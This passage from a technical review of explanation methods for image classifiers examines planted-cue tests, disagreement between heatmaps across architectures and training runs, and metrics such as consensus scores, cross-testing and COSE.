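Only people who had TCAV and knew about possible cues rejected the bad classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who have not been told about such cues, but their table is slightly more encouraging. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the bad classifier a median rating of 3 and the sound one a 4, while people without explanations gave both a 4. The explanations seem to have caused some doubt, though a 3 would not stop anyone from using the classifier. Medians on a five-point scale are also crude. For example, people who knew about possible cues but had no explanations rated the bad classifier above the sound one.

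*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It criticises earlier evaluations for using measures that cannot be compared across types of explanation, and proposes a measure that allows such comparisons. The criticism is partly fair, since the earlier 2022 study used SSIM for heatmaps and significance tests for everything else. Even if a computed score shows that an explanation contains information about a cue, a user study is needed to show that people notice it.

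Planted cues can also test computed scores. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) trained a model on a known false cue and applied its own faithfulness tests to it. The tests ranked a smoothed and squared version of Integrated Gradients above the plain one. If the tests are valid, the smoothed version should reveal the cue better. Researchers rarely check deletion scores this way.

### Synthetic images and stickers

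Some researchers generate the images themselves so that they can generate the correct heatmaps too. Tjoa and Guan's program generates pictures of ten classes: nine types of cell and an empty background. The cells differ in features such as a bar across the middle, the colour of the border or the number of tails. The program also produces a heatmap for each picture, with values of 0.9 for the distinguishing feature, 0.4 for the rest of the cell and 0 for the background.

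They trained AlexNet, ResNet34 and VGG to accuracies between 95 and 99 per cent and tested eight explanation methods. Recall, the share of the marked pixels that a heatmap highlights, was mostly low. The methods tended to highlight the edges of the cell's border and leave the cell's body blank. The plain gradient on AlexNet had the highest recall, partly because its heatmaps surrounded the cell with a broad halo.

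Tjoa and Guan show that heatmaps often do not match what people would regard as the explanation, but their data cannot show that the heatmaps are wrong about the network. They know which features distinguish the classes, but unlike the planted-cue studies, they did not test which of those features the networks used. A network can recognise a coloured border from a few of its pixels and need not use the cell's body, so a faithful heatmap could have very low recall.

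Gevaert and colleagues describe a test that works on ordinary photographs and an ordinary network. A researcher adds an adversarial patch, a sticker-like pattern designed to change the label, and measures how well the top-ranked pixels $T$ cover the patch $P$:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|T\cap P|}{|T\cup P|}$$

The label changed when the patch was added, so the patch must have caused the change. Gevaert and colleagues warn that such patches are full of sharp contrasts, so a method that simply marks high-contrast areas will score well. The network may also have needed only part of the patch.

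### From planted cues to natural images

Experimenters choose cues that a network will learn easily and that they can verify. Most are strong, visible, confined to one place and tied to a single class. A network trained on natural photographs may instead combine many weak cues, such as texture, lighting and typical backgrounds, and removing any one of them may not change the label. Success with a hospital tag is therefore good evidence that an explanation method works for tags and similar objects, but much weaker evidence that it works for diffuse cues. The blurred-background experiment came closest to testing a diffuse cue, and the explanations did badly on it.

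Failing a test with a known answer is better evidence of how a method will perform in other cases than passing one. If a method misses a cue that a network is known to use, or highlights one that the network ignores, it can't be counted on to find similar cues elsewhere.

Success with a known cue is also of limited use, because a developer who already suspects a hospital tag can test for it without a heatmap. The developer can paste the tag onto a few hundred X-rays and count how many labels change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to verify their networks. This measures the network's reliance on the tag directly. Explanations would be most valuable for suggesting the tag to a developer who doesn't yet suspect it. That developer has to look at an image that contains the tag, request the heatmap for the class associated with it, and recognise that the tag should not matter. The students who spotted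 the snow had the relevant images and heatmaps in front of them, in a sample of ten photographs.

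## How explanations differ between architectures on the same image

Two architectures often get different explanations for the same photograph. Attributing the difference to architecture requires knowing how much explanations vary when the architecture stays the same, because different explanation methods disagree about a single network, and training one architecture twice produces two networks with different heatmaps.

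### Disagreement without a change of architecture

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) measured how well six explanation methods agree on one ResNet-18, using 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both work by hiding parts of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, and other pairs of gradient methods agreed about as little.

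Much of this contrast probably comes from what the methods scored. LIME and KernelSHAP scored regions that people had outlined in advance, typically a few objects and a background, so their explanations had little room to differ. The gradient methods scored every pixel separately. If the scores keep their signs, two heatmaps can both concentrate on the dog and still have a correlation of about 0, because positive and negative scores alternate from pixel to pixel.

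Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered conflicting explanations. In a further study, 25 people chose between conflicting explanations of a model with seven input features. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, kept the architecture and the method fixed and changed only details of training that should not matter, such as the random seed or the order of the images. One of their networks was a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with many extra connections between layers, which looked for signs of fluid build-up in chest X-rays. Its accuracy stayed close to 76 per cent whatever the seed. To compare the SHAP heatmaps of two trained versions, they fitted a simple classifier that had to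 tell which version a heatmap came from. If it is right with frequency $M$, then for that pair

$$\text{Consistency} = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

Heatmaps that the classifier cannot tell apart give $M = 0.5$ and a consistency of 1. The DenseNet-121 had an average consistency of 0.33, which means the classifier told its heatmaps apart correctly about 83 per cent of the time. A ResNet18 for handwritten digits scored 0, although every version of it was about 99 per cent accurate. A support vector machine, an older kind of model with much less randomness in its training, scored 0.94.

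Watson and colleagues showed that retraining leaves a trace in the heatmaps that a classifier can recognise, but their consistency score doesn't measure how far the highlighted regions move. If retraining made every heatmap slightly brighter in one corner and changed nothing else, the classifier would always identify the version and the consistency would be 0, yet a viewer might notice no difference. A consistency of 0.33 therefore doesn't mean that the heatmaps overlap by a third, and it can't be compared directly with the correlations and overlaps that other researchers report between architectures.

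### How many pixels a network needs

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared networks by their minimal sufficient pixel sets, which are approximately the smallest sets of pixels that yield the original label on their own. They tested fifteen models, three from each of five architectures, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The architectures were three convolutional networks (ConvNeXt, ResNet152 and Inception) and two vision Transformers (ViT and EVA).

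Their tool, ReX, first estimates how responsible each pixel is for the label:

1. It divides the photograph at random into four parts, masks every combination of them and runs the model on each altered picture.
2. It gives more responsibility to parts that tend to appear in the pictures that keep the original label.
3. It divides the parts in those successful pictures into smaller ones and repeats the test.
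4. It starts again from a new random division, twenty times by default, and combines the results into a map.

Like DeepCover, ReX then adds the highest-ranked pixels to a masked image until the model gives the original label again. The procedure uses only the model's outputs, so it works the same way on every architecture. The resulting set of pixels is always sufficient to produce the label with the chosen masking value, but the model's confidence in that label may be very low.

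The table gives the range across each architecture's three models, for the 500 photographs with known labels.

| Architecture | Average area of the set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet152 | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

Kelly and colleagues call the large models "myopic" and suggest that their tiny sets may indicate overfitting. A small set shows that the model doesn't need the rest of the photograph, but the model may still use the rest when it is there. Recognising a husky from its eyes and one ear also isn't obviously a fault.

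All fifteen models had larger sets on average when their label was wrong. After allowing for differences between models, the increase was 2.6 percentage points of the image. Kelly and colleagues propose treating an unusually large set as a warning that the label may be wrong, though they admit that such a small effect may have little practical value. The warning level would also have to be set separately for each model, because a set of ordinary size for Inception would be enormous for EVA.

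### Whether the sets overlap

Two measures compare the sets $A$ and $B$ that two models need for the same photograph. The Dice coefficient is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixel in common:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The Hausdorff distance is the longest distance from any pixel in either set to the nearest pixel in the other.

Kelly and colleagues compared the most accurate model of each architecture on the photographs that all five labelled correctly. The average Dice coefficient between pairs of architectures ranged from 0.14, for EVA and Inception, to 0.30, for ConvNeXt and ViT. They conclude that different architectures do not rely on the same pixels.

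These numbers are hard to interpret without the sizes of the sets. EVA's sets cover about 5 per cent of the image and Inception's about 22 per cent, so the Dice coefficient would be only 0.38 even if every EVA set lay entirely inside the Inception set. The last two columns below are rough calculations from the average sizes.

| Pair | Measured | Smaller set entirely inside the larger | Pixels placed at random |
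|---|---|---|---|
| EVA and Inception | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| ResNet152 and Inception | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| EVA and ConvNeXt | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The explanations for ResNet152 and Inception overlap less than twice as much as randomly placed pixels would. Those for EVA and ConvNeXt have almost the same Dice coefficient as the first pair, but it is about five times the random level, so they agree on location much better than the raw coefficient suggests.

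Size also affects the Hausdorff distance, because a large set reaches further across the image and a single outlying pixel can determine the distance. Inception's sets were the furthest from those of most other models. Kelly and colleagues take this to mean that Inception uses different places in the image, but set size or an outlying pixel could also explain it.

The models differed most strikingly on a photograph of a seashell. ResNet152 needed very few pixels, in a region that none of the other models' pixel sets touched, while those sets clustered around the upper part of the shell. The Dice coefficient between ResNet152's set and one of the others was 0, and the Hausdorff distance was about 156. ReX started from the same random divisions for every model, so the difference came from how the models responded.

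Even so, ResNet152 may be able to recognise the shell from its upper part. ReX reports only the highest-ranked set of pixels, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that one image can contain several such sets. Showing ResNet152 only the pixels that the other models needed would determine whether it can recognise the shell from them.

Models can also give different labels when they need nearly the same region. For a photograph that ImageNet labels "home theater", EVA predicted "home theater" and a ConvNeXt predicted "television", although their sets were similar in size and position.

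### Stable within a network, different between networks

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared heatmaps from six pretrained networks: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins. Barlow Twins is a training method that needs no labels, applied here to a ResNet50. The networks predicted authenticity ratings, not object classes. People had rated how authentic they found each of 1,367 AI-generated pictures on a scale from 0 to 100.

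They froze the weights of each network and trained a small new output stage ten times, with different random starts and different divisions of the pictures. For four networks, the Grad-CAM heatmaps from the ten versions were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.99. The average was 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. With LIME, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.88.

To compare networks, they averaged each network's ten Grad-CAM heatmaps, which should remove random noise and raise agreement. The correlations between networks were still low to moderate. They were lower with LIME, and close to zero with a method that hides square patches of three sizes, except for 0.35 between VGG16 and VGG19. Even networks that predicted people's ratings about equally well had heatmaps that differed, such as Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, whose predictions had correlations of 0.62 and 0.63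 with the ratings.

Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that a network can predict people's judgements well without revealing which cues people use. Their data support this, but the contrast between stable and unstable heatmaps partly results from the study's design. Freezing a network keeps its feature maps the same in all ten versions, so only the importance given to each map can vary, whereas two different networks differ in every weight. A fairer baseline would be to train all of ResNet152 from scratch several times, and the chest X-ray results suggest its heatmaps would then vary more.

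Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in what the networks had learned. People tended to rate technically better pictures as more authentic, so a network could predict authenticity by detecting quality. After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the influence of quality, the VGG networks' predictions had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.03 with the authenticity ratings, while the other networks' correlations were still between 0.15 and 0.24. The VGG networks' Grad-CAM heatmaps also differed from those of the other networks. With the two methods that hide parts of the picture, the VGG networks' explanations were more similar to each other than those of any other pair.

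### Three architectures trained on the same pictures

In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) controlled training much more tightly. They trained VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny from scratch on the same three subsets of ImageNet, each with 80 classes, and enlarged or cropped every image to 512 by 512 pixels. They saved ten models from each training run, with accuracies from about 10 to 80 per cent, so readers can compare architectures at similar accuracy across the 90 models.

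Every model was explained with both Grad-CAM and CRAFT. CRAFT finds recurring patterns in the last feature maps, treats them as concepts, and estimates how much each one contributes to the prediction. The table gives the main findings from the paper's results section.

| Quality | Grad-CAM | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | No consistent trend with accuracy | On two of three scores, rises with accuracy for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny but stays low for VGG16 |
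| Response to randomised weights | Scores near zero for all three, so uninformative | Best on average for ConvNeXt-Tiny; worsens with accuracy for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny |
| Stability | Best for ConvNeXt-Tiny, worst for VGG16 | Best for VGG16, worst for ConvNeXt-Tiny at high accuracy |
| Simplicity | VGG16 sparsest, ConvNeXt-Tiny least sparse | About the same for all three |

Göller and colleagues' abstract and introduction conflict with these results, which deserve more weight. In the abstract, they write that explanations for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny become less sensitive to small changes in the image as training progresses. In the introduction, they add that "correctness", their name for the response to randomised weights, also improves. But in their measurements, Grad-CAM became much more sensitive for ResNet50 and slightly more sensitive for ConvNeXt-Tiny, and CRAFT's correctness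 scores got worse for both.

They also conclude that the two newer architectures have more stable explanations than VGG16. This is true of Grad-CAM, but CRAFT reverses the order, so which of the three has the most stable explanations depends on the method.

### Scores that reward a confident network

An earlier comparison by Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, seemed to find a clear winner. They tested nine explanation methods on twelve networks with five architectures: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2. Each architecture had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and ResNet-50 had two more versions trained on a mix of ordinary and altered images. They scored the explanations on insertion, deletion and two measures of localisation.

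ResNet-50's explanations had the best average rank and AlexNet's the worst. DenseNet-161 was the most accurate architecture but did not have the best explanations. Raters in the PASTA study also preferred heatmaps from ResNet-50, which seems to support the ranking. On deletion alone, however, ResNet-50 was among the worst and AlexNet was the best.

Nourelahi and colleagues traced this contradiction to confidence. Both removal scores average the probability of the label, so they depend on how high that probability was to begin with. Suppose two networks have equally good heatmaps. In both, removing pixels in four steps leaves 50, 20, 10 and 0 per cent of the original probability, and restoring them brings back 50, 80, 90 and 100 per cent. Only their starting confidence differs:

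| Starting probability | Deletion, lower is better | Insertion, higher is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The less confident network scores better on deletion and the more confident one scores better on insertion, although their heatmaps are equally good. Dividing by the starting probability would remove the difference in this example.

The real data showed the same pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between networks' average confidence and average deletion score. Adversarially trained networks are much less confident than ordinary ones, and they scored better on deletion but worse on insertion. For a photograph of a pay phone, the ordinary and adversarially trained GoogLeNet had visually similar heatmaps, but one scored better on deletion and the other on insertion. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using these scores to compare networks whose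 confidence differs.

The case for ResNet-50 is weaker because networks that rank high on insertion tend to rank low on deletion. The two largely cancel out in an average rank, so localisation determines which network ranks first. Localisation rewards heatmaps that fall on the object, regardless of which parts of the image the network used.

The same bias may affect the rise in faithfulness that Göller and colleagues found with CRAFT. Networks usually become more confident as they train, so removing important concepts can lower their output more. This can't fully explain the rise, because VGG16 also became more accurate but its faithfulness scores hardly rose.

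### Other possible causes

The table shows how far three of the studies rule out causes other than architecture.

| Possible cause | Kelly and colleagues | Re Depaolini and Hasson | Göller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of the last convolutional layer | Not involved | Affects Grad-CAM only | Finer for VGG16 |
| Input size | Differs | Same | Same |
| Pretraining | Differs | Differs for Barlow Twins | None |
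| Accuracy | Differs | Differs | Similar stages can be compared |
| Masking value | Always 0 | Zero for patches, average colour for LIME | Not involved in stability or simplicity |

A difference in grid size alone can make heatmaps disagree. Suppose VGG16 and ResNet50 both rely on a dog's eye, and each Grad-CAM heatmap highlights the single cell that contains it. VGG16's cell is half as wide, so the overlap is at most a quarter of the two cells' combined area. VGG16's heatmap is also sparser, which may be why VGG16 had the sparsest heatmaps in the experiment by Göller and colleagues. A simple check would be to average each two-by-two block of VGG16's cells before comparing the heatmaps.

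The grid does not explain why ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny differed there, since both shrink the image by a factor of 32 and so had a 16-by-16 grid. It also does not explain the low agreement that Re Depaolini and Hasson found with LIME and hidden patches, because those methods don't use the grid.

Input size matters most for the pixel sets, because Kelly and colleagues report them as a share of the image. Ten thousand pixels are 20 per cent of a 224 × 224 image but 4 per cent of a 512 × 512 one. A larger input also shows the same part of the scene in more detail, so the network may need less of the scene to recognise something.

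Pretraining is a serious alternative to architecture as an explanation for the same results. EVA and ConvNeXt-V2, the version of ConvNeXt in this study, had the smallest sets, and both learned from partly masked images before they learned any labels. That training could well help a network of any architecture recognise an object from a few visible pixels. The study also includes two versions of ViT Huge, whose sets averaged 15.6 and 10.3 per cent of the image, a larger gap than the one between the second version and any of the ResNets.

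Training can change heatmaps even when the architecture is the same. Nourelahi and colleagues found that adversarial training made gradient heatmaps fall on the marked object significantly more often, but made no significant difference to how well Grad-CAM heatmaps localised it. The apparent effect of training therefore depends on the explanation method.

Accuracy explains less of the difference in set size. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the less accurate models generally had larger sets. But Inception V4 and one ResNet152 were both right about 84 per cent of the time, and their sets averaged 23.0 and 14.4 per cent of the image. EVA Giant and ViT Large also had nearly equal accuracy, with sets of 5.4 and 9.9 per cent.

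The masking value affects how a pixel set should be interpreted. ReX sets masked pixels to 0 after the image has been prepared for the network, so they are not necessarily black. A network that performs poorly on masked images needs more of the original to recognise anything, so Inception's large sets may mainly reflect its sensitivity to masking. Kelly and colleagues regard the size of a set as a sign of how well a model tolerates masked images, and suggest that another masking value might suit different models. Repeating the measurements with blurred or noisy masks would show whether the architectures stay in the same order.

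ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny differed in stability and sparsity even though their training data, input size and grid were the same, which is the best evidence here that network layout itself matters. But Göller and colleagues did not measure whether the two networks' heatmaps highlighted different places in the same image. That would require training each architecture several times on the same data and using the same measure to compare heatmaps within and between architectures.

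*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) made a similar comparison for models of tabular data, such as credit records. It used 24 datasets, kept only the cases in which all the models gave the same prediction, and compared how SHAP ranked the features. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.68 between models built from decision trees, but 0.42 between a tree model and a linear one.

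In a stricter test, Thackshanaramana trained the tree model XGBoost with different random seeds and found perfect agreement between the models' explanations, against 0.37 between XGBoost and a linear model. The seed normally has no effect on XGBoost's default training, so the XGBoost models were probably identical and their perfect agreement proves little. Neural networks gave a more useful baseline. Their explanations had an average correlation of 0.55 with each other and 0.51 with those of tree or linear models, so switching to another kind of model lowered agreement only slightly. If image classifiers behave similarly, much of the disagreement between two architectures would also appear between two training runs of the same architecture.

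## Using disagreement between architectures to judge explanations

When two networks classify the same photograph, their labels may match or differ, and so may their heatmaps. Some researchers treat agreement between explanations as a sign of quality, while others want explanations to differ whenever the networks behave differently. The conclusions a comparison can support depend on which of the four combinations of labels and heatmaps occurs.

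### Four cases on one photograph

| | Similar heatmaps | Different heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | The networks may rely on the same evidence, or the method may be ignoring both networks | Both heatmaps may be faithful |
| Different labels | The heatmaps do not show what separates the networks | The highlighted regions may account for the different labels, but this needs a test |

If both networks classify the image as a husky and both heatmaps highlight the face, the networks may well rely on the face. But a method that mostly traces edges, such as Guided Backpropagation, would give similar heatmaps for almost any two networks.

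Even faithful heatmaps can fail to show how networks differ in combining the highlighted regions. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li divided photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets that kept at least 90 per cent of a network's confidence. They then removed patches from these sets and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least 50 per cent. ResNet50 had about 300 of these smaller sets per photograph and ConvNeXt-Tiny about 5,400, although their minimal sets were of similar size. Hiding one highlighted patch would therefore usually reduce ResNet50's confidence more than ConvNeXt-Tiny's.

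If the labels match but the heatmaps differ, one network may recognise a husky by its muzzle and the other by its ears. A single network can also have several regions that are each sufficient for the label. Jiang and colleagues found about seven minimal sufficient sets per photograph for ResNet50 and ten for ConvNeXt-Tiny. A method that reports only one set per network, such as ReX, can therefore make two networks look more different than they are.

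Suppose two networks give an image different labels but their heatmaps match. Both respond only to the dog's face, but one scores "husky" 2.0 and "wolf" 1.8, while the other gives the reverse. Both heatmaps show a bright patch on the face, and both are faithful. The labels differ because the networks weigh the face differently, which the heatmaps don't show.

This case is probably common, because the heatmaps for two likely labels often resemble each other even within one network. *CASE* (2025) compares the heatmaps for a network's two most likely labels and finds that, for most methods, the two overlap by more than half on VGG. A heatmap for the contrast "why husky and not wolf?", as proposed in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, would suit the comparison better.

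When two networks give an image different labels and different heatmaps, the difference in heatmaps does not necessarily explain the difference in labels, because networks that agree on a label often have different heatmaps too. Suppose one network answers "husky" with a heatmap on the muzzle, and another answers "wolf" with a heatmap on the snow. These heatmaps differ in both the network and the label they explain. Making heatmaps for both labels in both networks separates the two effects. Covering the snow then tests whether the second network changes its answer.

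### Agreement as a sign of quality

None of the four cases shows which explanation is better. In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) instead compared each network with a large group. They used the same method to explain every network's label for an image, averaged the explanations into a consensus, and gave each network a consensus score for how similar its explanation was to that average.

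For LIME, let $L_{ik}$ be the weight of region $k$ in the explanation of model $i$, and let $m$ be the number of models. The consensus weight of the region and the score of the model are

$$c_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{L_{ik}^2}{\lVert L_i\rVert}, \qquad s_i = \frac{L_i\cdot c}{\lVert L_i\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, so a score of 1 means the lists are proportional. Squaring removes the sign of a weight, so a region that counts strongly against the label adds as much to the consensus as one that counts equally strongly for it. For SmoothGrad, they rescaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, averaged the results, and used a similarity measure that falls as a heatmap's distance from the average grows.

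They applied this to 81 networks on ImageNet and 85 on photographs of birds. More accurate networks tended to have higher consensus scores:

| Correlation | LIME | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus score and accuracy, ImageNet | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Consensus score and accuracy, birds | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Consensus score and match with bird outlines | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The consensus matched the outlines of the birds better than any single network's explanation. The scores depended little on which networks were in the group. When Li and colleagues scored 16 ResNets alongside 20 different random selections of other networks, the new scores had an average correlation of 0.96 with the original ones.

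Among the ResNets, however, the positive correlation with accuracy disappeared. ResNet18 classified 71.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly and had a consensus score of 0.82, while a 200-layer variant classified 79.3 per cent correctly and scored 0.79. Much of the overall correlation probably comes from weak networks such as AlexNet, which had an accuracy of 57.5 per cent and a score of 0.59. A low score may help identify a poor network but is much less useful for choosing between good ones.

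A small example shows what the score measures. Three models label a photograph "husky", and LIME gives these weights to four regions:

| | Muzzle | Ears | Snow | Trees | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| Consensus | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.21 | |

Model C's explanation may be faithful, since C may rely on the background. Its score is low because the other two models rely on something else, and the 0.46 comes entirely from the explanation's own contribution to the average. If two more models with the same weights as C join the group, C's score rises to 0.83 and the scores of A and B fall to 0.53, although none of the original models or explanations has changed.

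The consensus score therefore measures how typical an explanation is. Typical explanations could still be better on average if networks made independent mistakes, but networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same shortcuts. Li and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them all on the same bird photographs. They acknowledge that including only well-known, well-performing models may bias the analysis. Their images contained one main object each, and they found that the consensus may not match the objects' outlines when an image contains several.

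They also asked people to compare explanations from five networks. Each person saw LIME or SmoothGrad explanations from two unnamed networks for the same image and chose the explanation that better revealed the model's reasoning. The preferred network got three points, or each got one point for a tie.

| | DenseNet161 | ResNet152 | VGG16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average points from users | 1.72 | 1.63 | 1.59 | 1.17 | 0.84 |
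| Consensus score with LIME | 0.849 | 0.846 | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.594 |

The two rankings are identical. Five networks can be ranked in 120 ways, so this is unlikely to be chance. But the participants could not observe any network's reasoning, and probably favoured explanations that covered the object neatly. Consensus explanations also cover the object, so both rankings may reflect plausibility.

Li and colleagues say that their score does not measure interpretability directly, and they call its correlation with interpretability "coincidental". *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, nevertheless lists the consensus method among ways to evaluate how interpretable a model is. The evidence does not support this stronger use, because a network can be easy to understand and still rely on something unusual.

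Re Depaolini and Hasson merged the predictions of several networks into one predictor, then masked pixels to see how its output changed. An explanation of this merged predictor is easier to test than an average of heatmaps, which may not describe any network, because researchers can check it against the predictor's outputs.

### Showing one network's evidence to another

In cross-testing, Jiang and colleagues compare networks by their behaviour instead of by how much their heatmaps overlap. They make a heatmap for one network, reveal the highest-ranked regions on a blurred copy of the photograph, and give the resulting image to a second network. If the second network recognises the object, the regions that were important for the first network are also informative for the second.

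The score is the insertion score described earlier, which depends on how confident a network is in general. Jiang and colleagues correct for this with

$$\bar{s} = \frac{s-b}{t-b}$$

where $s$ is the raw score, $t$ is the network's average confidence on original photographs and $b$ is its average confidence on fully blurred ones. Suppose both of two networks have an average confidence of 0.1 on blurred pictures, but one averages 0.9 on originals and the other 0.5. Raw scores of 0.7 and 0.4 then both become 0.75.

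In tests of convolutional networks and Transformers on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, networks of the same type responded most similarly to each other's regions. The following table gives the networks' confidence in the correct label for two partly revealed photographs.

| Network | Spoonbill, regions chosen for VGG19 | Bakery, regions chosen for Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 0.83 | 0.48 |
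| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Swin-T, a Transformer | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, a Transformer | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| DeiT-S taught by a convolutional network | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Every network recognised the spoonbill from the regions chosen for VGG19, but VGG19 did not recognise the bakery from those chosen for Swin-T. On average, regions chosen for older convolutional networks also worked well for all types, while regions chosen for ConvNeXt worked much less well for the older networks. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the older networks use fewer features, probably a subset of those that newer ones use.

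Alternatively, the older networks, which were trained on less varied images, may cope worse with partly blurred pictures. VGG19 scored 0.98 on the spoonbill, so it can handle some of these pictures, but the method had searched for regions that suited VGG19. Testing VGG19 on pictures with random regions revealed would help to distinguish between the two possible reasons.

Cross-testing is most useful when the labels match and the heatmaps differ. If each network recognises the husky from the regions highlighted in the other's heatmap, the heatmaps show alternative sets of evidence that both networks can use. If one network fails, the two differ in the evidence they can use. Neither result shows that a heatmap is faithful to the network it came from. A heatmap that always covers the whole dog would do well in a cross-test even if the original network had relied on the snow.

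### Asking the heatmap to change with the label

Daroya, Sun and Maji, in *COSE*, turned agreement and disagreement into a score for explanation methods. COSE stands for consistency and sensitivity. Consistency is the average similarity between heatmaps when an altered image keeps its label. Sensitivity is the average dissimilarity when the label changes, either because the image has changed or because the model has. They measure similarity with SSIM and combine the two:

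$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2\cdot\text{consistency}\cdot\text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

This harmonic mean penalizes imbalance between the two scores. A method with 0.9 for consistency and 0.3 for sensitivity gets 0.45, while one with 0.6 for both gets 0.6. A method that highlighted the same blob in the middle of every picture would score 0, because it would have perfect consistency but no sensitivity. A method that produced new random noise each time would also score close to 0, because it would have hardly any consistency.

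The networks had seen the alterations, such as flips, small rotations and changes in brightness, in training, so this method avoids the strange pictures that removal scores create. When an image is flipped or rotated, the calculation reverses the change in the heatmap before comparing heatmaps. In one example, a ResNet50 kept the label "flamingo" for one altered photograph, and the Grad-CAM heatmap stayed similar. Another alteration changed the label to "ibis", and the heatmap changed too.

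Daroya and colleagues scored seven methods on five datasets. They used four architectures, each with two kinds of pretraining. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Method | Average over all settings | ResNet50 on bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.7 | 44.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.3 | 60.1 |
| LIME | 60.1 | 55.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 57.9 | 52.4 |
| Grad-CAM++, a variant with second-order gradients | 54.6 | 40.7 |

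Grad-CAM had the best average but did badly with ResNet50 on birds. Telling two similar species apart may depend on a small patch of plumage, and a broad heatmap can stay almost the same when the label changes.

They also conclude that Transformers have better explanations than convolutional networks, perhaps because each part of a Transformer has access to the whole image. The averages favour Transformers for every method. But with Grad-CAM++, ConvNeXt scored higher than both Transformers on all five datasets, and ResNet50 lowered the convolutional average. The result also conflicts with the ratings in PASTA, where people gave Grad-CAM heatmaps from ResNet50 higher scores than those from a vision Transformer, although they were judging something other than stability and responsiveness.

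COSE needs no human opinions, but it assumes that the evidence changes when the label changes. In the example with the dog's face, a tiny change in the weights could turn "husky" into "wolf" while the face remained the only evidence. A faithful heatmap would stay the same and get a worse sensitivity score. Conversely, a network may keep its label while switching from the muzzle to the ears, and a heatmap that showed the switch would get a worse consistency score.

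The models in this study were versions of the same network saved at different stages of training, so COSE tests whether a heatmap tracks changes in a network as it trains. Applying the same rule to a comparison of ResNet50 and ConvNeXt would need further evidence, because their heatmaps may differ for reasons unrelated to the label.

### Choosing images for the comparison

On an easy photograph, almost every network gives the same label, so there is little difference in behaviour to explain. In *Let's disagree to agree*, Cheung, Grant and colleagues (2024) looked for photographs on which networks disagree, to find out which networks best resemble biological vision. The same photographs could also help test explanations.

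They collected the labels of 1,355 vision models. If $T_{ij}$ models give label $j$ to image $i$ and $n_i$ models label it in total, the agreement on the image is

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_j T_{ij}^2 - n_i}{n_i(n_i-1)}$$

This is the probability that two models picked at random give the same label. With ten models, it is 1 if all predict "husky", 0.8 if one predicts "wolf" instead, and 0.44 if they split five to five. The formula does not use the correct label, so it also works on photographs that nobody has labelled.

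Models at every level of accuracy disagreed on the 1,000 photographs with the lowest agreement. A researcher could show people two networks' heatmaps for such an image and ask which network gave which label. Identical heatmaps would not help them answer, even if both were faithful. Models also sometimes disagree simply because two labels both fit the picture, so the results would not represent ordinary photographs.

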